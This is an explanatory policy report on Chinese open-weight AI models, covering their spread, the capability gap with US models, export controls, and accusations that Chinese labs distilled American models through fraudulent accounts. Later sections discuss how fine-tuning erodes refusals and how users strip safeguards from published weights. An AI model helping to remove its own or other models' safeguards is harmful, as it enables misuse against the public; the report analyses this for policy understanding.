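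Within a week of R1's release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, used the Chinese model to argue against President Biden's executive order on AI safety. He wrote that DeepSeek showed how competitive the AI race would be, and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Trump had revoked it on 20 January, the day R1 came out, so DeepSeek cannot have been the reason.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that alarmed Americans and led Congress to create NASA and fund science education. Both events came as a surprise, but they had little else in common. The Soviet Union had reached orbit first, with a secret state rocket programme. DeepSeek, a private company, used American-designed chips to roughly match a model that OpenAI had already released, then published the weights and much of the method.

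OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and said he would bring some releases forward. Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

### Bans on the app

Governments restricted DeepSeek's app before settling on a view of the model. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January. Texas barred the app from state devices the next day, and Taiwan told its government agencies not to use it. Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government devices on 4 February. South Korean ministries blocked access that week, and the country's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended from mid-February until late April. Members of both parties in the US Congress introduced a bill to ban the app from federal devices. Britain warned users about their data but did not ban the app.

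The main worry was about users' data. DeepSeek said in its privacy policy that it stored this data in China, where the law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence. The company's security was also poor. In late January, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access one of its databases, which included chat histories.

These objections apply to the app and to DeepSeek's own online service. A company that downloads R1 and runs it on its own servers does not have to send DeepSeek any data. Microsoft began offering the model to its cloud customers on 29 January. Banning the app does not address the separate problems raised by the weights, such as how the model behaves and how easily users can remove its safeguards.

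### The response in Beijing

China's leaders had noticed DeepSeek before Wall Street did. On 20 January its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked business people and academics for comments on a draft of the government's annual report. After foreign governments began banning DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry accused them of politicising trade and technology, and said that China never required companies to collect or store data illegally.

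On 17 February Xi Jinping held a televised meeting in Beijing with the heads of leading private companies, his first such meeting since 2018. Liang attended, along with Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Pony Ma of Tencent and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Jack Ma had largely withdrawn from public life after regulators stopped the share sale of his finance company, Ant, in 2020. Xi told the group that their difficulties were temporary and that it was a good time for private business to show what it could do.

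Many foreign commentators took this as a sign that Beijing was backing its leading AI companies, which is plausible, but the guests also included makers of cars, batteries and animal feed, and Liang was not among the six who gave speeches. China's economy was weak and a new round of American tariffs had just begun, so Xi had reason to reassure private business regardless of DeepSeek. A week later Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Like its American counterparts, it evidently did not think R1 meant AI would need less hardware.

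## How Chinese open-weight models spread, and how far behind they are

In 2024 Z.ai, a Beijing start-up then called Zhipu AI, kept its best model closed. The attention that R1 received changed its managers' minds. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports two reasons given by Li Zixuan, a product director there. The first was that managers had realised a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API, the paid connection through which customers' software uses a model on the developer's servers. The second was that American customers would not trust an API run by a Chinese company, so Z.ai could reach them only with weights they could run themselves.

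### Why companies publish their weights

Chinese developers have few chips to spare for serving users, but when they publish a model's weights, cloud companies abroad can run it on their own chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much compute as the United States. Tech Policy Press lists the chip shortage among the motives for open release, along with the need to attract investors and staff. Publishing the weights also lets Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware and software to the models.

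Alibaba has a more direct commercial reason, because free Qwen models can bring customers to its cloud business, the largest in China. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) adds that free models lower the prices American developers can charge for theirs. That may be deliberate or just a result of ordinary price competition. Pressure from rivals also mattered. The head of the search company Baidu had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5.

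The Chinese government has promoted open-source technology since at least its 2017 AI plan, and it presents open models abroad as a gift to developing countries. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), finds that the government has mostly created favourable conditions for open-weight developers rather than subsidising them, and that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state help. Companies can still keep their models closed. ByteDance has done so with Doubao, and Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max only through its API. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted more API revenue. Beijing seems to have encouraged a strategy that many companies already had business reasons to follow.

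### The main model families

More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish powerful models. These are five of the best-known families, each with a model from 2025:

| Family | Developer | Model | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, funded by a hedge fund | R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Qwen | Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company | Qwen3 (largest version) | 235 billion | 22 billion |
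| Kimi | Moonshot AI, a start-up | K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| GLM | Z.ai, a start-up from Tsinghua University | GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion |
| MiniMax | MiniMax, a start-up | M2 | 230 billion | 10 billion |

All five are mixture-of-experts models, like V3. Qwen is the broadest family. It supports 119 languages, and its smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, is small enough to run on a phone. Moonshot concentrated on coding and agents. The flagships have since grown. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The same month, Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 Max and, as NDTV reported, said it planned to publish this model's weights.

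### From licence to product

A model's licence determines what others may do with its weights. DeepSeek's original licence for V3 restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. It released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything, and Alibaba used the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 for Qwen3. Moonshot allowed commercial use of Kimi K2 but required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases by September 2026, and none came with the full information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

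Running an open-weight model requires downloading its weights and finding enough chips. When the US government's testing body, CAISI, evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, and ran them on rented Nvidia chips. It then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that its copy worked. Few people have enough chips to run the largest models. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the GPU memory of a server with eight H200s.

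Most users therefore rely on a hosting company. American hosts such as Together and Fireworks run Chinese models on their own servers and charge by the token, usually without paying the developer. They compete on price. A company that wants a more specialised model can also fine-tune one by training the published weights further on its own examples. Singapore's national AI programme fine-tuned Qwen to build a regional language model.

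Developers can still give themselves a head start by releasing a model before its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but uploaded the weights only on 27 July, so for 11 days customers could use it only through Moonshot's own services.

### How widely people use them

Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face and American developers' models for 15.8%. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family. However, download counts don't reliably measure use, because an automated system may fetch the same model hundreds of times, while a hosting company can download it once and serve a million people. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from other sites, including Alibaba's ModelScope, which is popular in China.

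Derivative models show whether developers are building on a model family. Chinese models were the basis for 63% of the new derivatives published on Hugging Face in September 2025, and by March 2026 Qwen alone had more than 100,000, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). The 63% figure comes from the ATOM Project, which campaigns for more American open models and so has an interest in showing a large Chinese lead, but CAISI's own count showed the same trend. Many derivatives are hobby projects or compressed copies with few users, and commercial ones often never appear on Hugging Face. In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, after a user noticed the Kimi name in the software.

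Token traffic is closer to actual use. In the 30 days to 7 October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, more than any other model. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash third, with 55.2 trillion, followed by another Chinese model, from Tencent. But developers who use OpenRouter tend to compare prices, and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. OpenRouter's figures also exclude models that organisations run on their own machines, such as the versions of DeepSeek that at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had installed by March 2025.

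Tokens are also worth very different amounts. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models, Chinese and other, handled about a third of AI use but earned 4% of the revenue. If both figures cover the same market, a unit of use earned about a twelfth as much on an open model as on a closed one:

(4% / 33%) / (96% / 67%) ≈ 0.08

Evidence of American companies' use of Chinese models is mostly anecdotal. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service. Larridin, which measures companies' use of AI, told Fortune that Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American ones. The 75% figure, as reported, is an estimate of what the models can do, not how much companies use them.

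People seem to have started using Chinese open-weight models for serious work well after the models drew publicity. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. The paper contrasts R1 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models profitable to sell.

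### Three per cent or eight months

Some estimates of the gap with American models are given as percentages of a score, and others in months. China Daily reports two percentages, one from Stanford's 2026 AI Index and one from Bloomberg Intelligence, which used LiveBench, a benchmark covering areas such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long the best open-weight models take to match closed ones. It has also used the index to compare Chinese and American models since 2023.

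Mozilla used data from the research organisation METR on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla is an advocate for open models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro itself, and followed it with CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking and related skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

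| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | Best US and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench, after V4.1-Flash's release in September 2026 | 3% |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
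| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, cyber tasks only | 4–7 months |

The gap in percentage points and the lag in months are compatible, as CAISI's results for V4-Pro show. On a set of 30 hard school mathematics problems, V4-Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. With V4-Pro at 97%, the mathematics test could not have shown a gap of more than three points, because GPT-5.5 had full marks.

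CAISI estimates a single ability score for each model and a difficulty for each task, from which it calculates the model's odds of success. A lead of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. V4-Pro's ability came out at 800 and GPT-5.5's at 1,260, so on any given task:

GPT-5.5's odds / V4-Pro's odds = 10^((1,260 − 800) / 400) ≈ 14

The same difference in ability can produce a small gap in success rates on an easy task and a large one on a harder task. If V4-Pro solves an easy task 97% of the time (odds of about 32 to 1), GPT-5.5 solves it 99.8% of the time (about 457 to 1), a gap of less than three percentage points. On a harder task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 93% of the time (14 to 1), a gap of 43 points.

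CAISI estimated the lag in months by finding an older American model with about the same overall ability as V4-Pro. The closest was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4-Pro had matched American models only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private ones, which developers can't prepare for. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it also found V4-Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and Epoch AI's long-run average for the lag is nearly as long.

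The 2.7% figure is harder to interpret. Stanford's previous AI Index measured the gap with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the new figure seems to come from the same source. Like chess ratings, Arena ratings have an arbitrary zero, so a percentage of a rating means very little. In December 2025, Arena rated the original R1 at 1,373 and a DeepSeek model released eight months after it, in September, at 1,421, a rise of 3.5%.

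Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the top US and Chinese models' benchmark scores at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and then 3%. In the last comparison, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The narrowing gap is evidence that Chinese models are catching up on this test, though scores also bunch together as the best models approach the maximum.

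Estimates of the lag in months also depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed one in at least 5% of statistical resamplings. This generous test gives an average lag of four months, which grows to six when the open model must score higher outright. The average gap on the index was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it takes about seven months to rise 8 points.

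The choice of benchmarks can make as much difference. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index of mostly public tests and matched GLM-5.2 to an American model only 3.4 months older, while CAISI's figure was six months. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index when the best closed model scored 60.

Most of the evidence up to mid-2026 fits a lag of four to eight months, with the lower figures coming from public benchmarks and lenient matching. The lag may have shrunk since. Kimi K3 topped a leaderboard for coding web pages within a day of its release, and Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly fallen to weeks (*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026). But a joint British and American test found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber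 Capabilities*, 2026). All these comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

### American open-weight models

The Trump administration made open models part of its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan argued that open models could become global standards and that the United States needed leading ones "founded on American values". It proposed giving researchers and start-ups better access to compute, but let developers decide whether to publish their models. It also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and, according to CAISI's parent agency, NIST, to assess the adoption of foreign AI.

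Two weeks later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. By December 2025 gpt-oss-120b was the highest-rated American open model on Chatbot Arena, but 22 Chinese releases ranked above it. Only three of those 22 beat it on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of ten tests. Arena voters reward pleasant answers as well as correct ones, so the Arena ranking probably exaggerates how far behind OpenAI's model was.

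The ATOM Project, launched in August 2025, called for American laboratories with at least 10,000 advanced chips each to build open models. Briefly's *The US Needs an Open Source AI Intervention to Beat China* describes a growing number of experts who worried about losing open-source AI to China. A year later, American open models still trailed Chinese ones by a wide margin. In July 2026 Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the strongest open model from outside China, scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Counterpoint Research put Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 above 50. Meta, whose Llama models had once been the leading open models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an API.

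American developers have a good reason not to publish their best models, since doing so would undercut their main source of income. Some have instead lobbied Washington against open-weight models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that they would hardly bother lobbying unless they saw a serious competitor (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). By July, officials were also considering whether to restrict Chinese open models in the United States.

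### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government also has doubts about giving away the best models. In May 2026 Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, proposed three tiers of regulation at a meeting convened by China's highest court. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the government, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the technology most important to national security would generally stay closed. By early July, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

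On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that 23 are in AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Of the 40, 14 would be banned and 26 restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

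The ministry called the revision routine and said it targeted no country. One reason it gave was misuse, including AI-written malicious code. The public could comment until 15 November, and in the meantime exporters had to register the listed technologies before sending them abroad.

The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so it would not apply to V4-Pro or Kimi K3. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model on servers abroad, but not when foreign customers use it through an API.

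A new model is not public until its developer uploads the weights. If it contained restricted technology, the first upload would apparently need a licence, which would let Beijing block the release. Even a simplified licence could cause a significant delay. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind the best closed models, so a three-month review would nearly double the lag for users outside China.

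## The accusation that Chinese labs copied American models

American companies and officials have another explanation for how Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier. They say the developers train their models on the answers of American ones. OpenAI made this charge within days of the market fall in January 2025. By September 2026, three US security agencies were calling the practice the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy.

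### How one model learns from another

Training makes a model more likely to produce each token of its training text. If the text is a stronger model's solution to a hard problem, the student model learns which method to try, when to check a result and when to run code. With enough examples, it applies what it has learned to new problems. Finding good solutions by trial and error takes much more compute, because most early attempts fail.

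In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015, the student copies the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. It minimises:

loss = − sum over all tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

If a teacher model gives three candidate words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the student model learns all three numbers from one example. A customer of Claude or GPT normally sees only the word the model picked, so the student needs many more examples to learn the same probabilities. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI therefore prefers to call the modern practice training on synthetic data in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

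Training a model on another model's outputs can still work very well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists AIME scores for the smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions. The model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, close to R1's 79.8%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

A developer can also use a stronger model to invent training tasks, remove errors from existing data, or grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that checking a sum takes little ability, but judging whether a program still works after being translated into another programming language takes a very capable grader.

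Most distillation is routine. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics often train on commercial models' outputs. The main American developers object when a customer uses the outputs to build a competing product, which their terms of service forbid. Helen Toner, who leads the research centre CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee in April 2026 that this is a breach of contract. She added that recreating a competitor's training data this way might also count as taking trade secrets (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Anthropic also objects because it does not sell access to Claude in China.

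### The charges, from R1 to Kimi K3

In late January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, the White House adviser David Sacks told Fox News that month that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. OpenAI and Microsoft opened an investigation, but neither Sacks nor OpenAI published the evidence.

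During the peer review of its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models, though the web pages in V3's training text included some of those models' answers. R1-Zero gives the denial some support, because it learned to reason without worked examples to imitate. R1 did not need copied reasoning, but V3 may have benefited from the GPT-written text in its training data.

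OpenAI went further in a memo to the House committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had collected outputs from OpenAI's models despite its restrictions. OpenAI admitted that its countermeasures had not ended the practice.

Anthropic published the most detailed company report 11 days later. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Most of the traffic targeted Claude's skills in coding and using software tools. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers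 and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

Anthropic did not publish the records behind its report, and it competes with all three companies. It also used the report to argue for export controls, which it had long supported. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity on their own services, though Google did not name the companies responsible. Toner judged the evidence strong.

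On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would list the companies responsible for the copying and allow sanctions on them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models in a memorandum to federal agencies known as NSTM-4. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that the administration planned to share intelligence with American developers and help them build defences.

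In July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios wrote in a post that the government had information that Moonshot had developed it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Lambert doubts that Fable made much difference to K3, because the two models came out too close together (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

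### The security agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advisory AA26-251A, accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Their central claim, quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, is that such campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The details below come from The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

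| Company | American models allegedly used | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude (including Fable 5), GPT, Gemini | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service and agent skills in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Training M2 |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT-5 | Coding and agent skills in Step 4 |
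| Z.ai | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. But that figure covers only the original V3, and of the models SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's alleged targets, only some GPT-4 variants existed when V3 and R1 came out. Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5 came later, so DeepSeek could have used them only for updates such as V3.1. Most of the alleged campaign therefore has no bearing on the $5.6 million.

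The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. SecureWorld notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence that the government directed or coordinated the campaigns. The advisory is also not entirely independent of the companies' reports, since it repeats Anthropic's account of MiniMax switching models within 24 hours.

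One recommendation was that developers secretly give suspected distillers subtly worse answers. The Next Web objects that developers will sometimes suspect ordinary customers, who would then pay for bad answers and have no way of knowing.

### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry responded the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the charges groundless, described distillation as a common, neutral technique, and accused Washington of protecting a monopoly in computing power. It said American companies had also distilled many Chinese models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Osmonbekov reports that the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance. None of the six companies answered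 The Next Web's requests for comment.

The ministry had taken a similar position on Kimi K3 in July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread among companies in both countries. It is hard to see why only Chinese companies would avoid distilling foreign models.

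The charge of double standards is partly fair. American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers for training on their work without permission. American use of Chinese models is a weaker example, because R1's MIT licence allows distillation, while Anthropic and OpenAI have not given competitors permission to distil their models.

### How much distillation can explain

Anthropic counted exchanges, whereas developers measure training data in tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so the total would be:

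16 million × 10,000 to 25,000 ≈ 160 billion to 400 billion tokens

V3's main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens, so this is only 1% to 3% as much text. It is a great deal, however, for the later stage in which a developer teaches a finished base model to reason or use tools. CNAS cites an estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for R1's fine-tuning examples, and Lambert's team used about 20 billion for a similar stage of its Olmo 3 model. The three companies' shares of the traffic were also very different:

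| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 times |

A third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times as large as R1's set, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS claims. The traffic was also split unevenly, with MiniMax accounting for nearly four fifths of it. DeepSeek, the company American politicians mention most, took less than its R1 set contained, and Lambert expected the effect on its next model to be negligible.

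These figures may be too low, since Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service. They could also overstate the benefit, because the token estimate rests on a guess about the length of an exchange, and researchers have often found that training on a stronger model's outputs made the student model worse.

Reinforcement learning limits how much a model can gain from copied answers. In a method such as GRPO, the model being trained has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the compute, and no other model can do this for it. Beren, whose company Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, describes distilled data in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) as mostly a "cold start" and says the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important for this reason.

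A good start still matters, because GRPO needs questions that the model sometimes gets right. A student model trained on a few thousand good solutions may get one attempt in 16 right where it previously got none, and training can then build on that success. CNAS similarly argues that distillation's effects compound. The benefit is probably largest when a company enters a new field, such as agent work, without its own training data.

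Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounted for at most a sixfold saving in that case. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Leading American companies have roughly ten times as much compute, so a threefold saving, for example, would still leave a Chinese company more than three times behind.

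Nobody has directly measured how much distillation helps. According to CNAS, that would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS instead infers that distillation must be worthwhile, because companies in such a competitive market would not otherwise do it. That is reasonable, but distillation could be worthwhile without being the main reason for a company's success. For some companies, it may just be cheaper than hiring experts to write examples. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worse for independent start-ups than for large technology companies with their own data.

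Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese companies could follow so closely. She also cited their genuine innovation and the theft of American technology by hackers and insiders. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had cut the cost of attention calculations by about a factor of ten. Distillation cannot account for those savings, because Claude's answers to coding questions would not have given DeepSeek its mixture-of-experts design or its 8-bit arithmetic. The advisory's word "core" may describe MiniMax's use of Claude, but the public evidence does not support applying it to all six companies.

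### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

The accusers also make a safety argument. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that distillation may copy capabilities without the accompanying safety measures. Kratsios makes a stronger claim in NSTM-4, quoted by ASIS International, that the campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models".

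The concern is well founded for protections outside the model. American developers filter requests and answers and ban abusive accounts. A student model cannot acquire these protections by training on Claude's answers. Anyone who wants similar protections has to rebuild them, and no developer can enforce them on downloaded weights.

Refusals are different, because training puts them in the teacher's weights and they appear in its answers. A student can learn them if its training data includes enough of them. A company that asks only about coding will collect very few, and it may delete those it finds. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can also erode the refusals a model already has, even when all the examples are harmless.

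But distillation does not "strip" Claude's safeguards from the student model, which never had them. The student's developer can train it to refuse, as DeepSeek did in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. Developers can evidently distil restrictions too. Anthropic's report describes DeepSeek using Claude to write evasive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

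Anthropic's report includes no test of whether distilled models are less safe than comparable models trained on other data. Weak safeguards in a Chinese model would not show that distillation caused them, because a company that neglects safety training can produce an unsafe model from any data. Distillation increases the danger if it makes an unsafe model more capable. For open-weight models, though, publishing the weights is the larger problem, because users can then remove the model's refusals, whatever data it was trained on.

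## How the AI Diffusion Rule worked and why it was dropped

On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, the outgoing Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule dealt mainly with advanced AI chips. It required a licence to send them anywhere in the world, then exempted or capped buyers according to where they were located and headquartered. It also introduced the first US export controls on model weights that companies keep private, though no government can recall weights once they are published. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce it.

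### Three tiers and a cap for each country

The top tier was the United States and 18 allies: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway and ten members of the European Union. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without a licence, after certifying that they would not pass them on. The bottom tier was China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. By default, BIS refused licences for chip sales to these countries and to their companies' operations elsewhere.

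All other countries fell into a middle group, about 120 of them according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). This group included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the other 17 EU members, so Germany had no cap but Poland did.

Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP, the US measure of processing power, of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap in H100s was:

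790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Newer chips would have used up the cap faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the cap would have allowed about 22,000 of them. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. A government could get up to double its cap by giving Washington security assurances.

Each buyer in the middle tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and BIS did not count these chips towards the country's cap. BIS combined the purchases of a parent company and its subsidiaries so that one group could not multiply its allowance. Exporters had to give notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

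### Approved data-centre operators

A cap of 49,900 H100s is small for a country with several large cloud providers. BIS therefore let data-centre operators apply for an approval that replaced individual licences and exempted them from the country caps.

Companies based in the top tier could apply for universal approval, which let them build anywhere outside the bottom tier. They could put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have installed up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as Malaysia.

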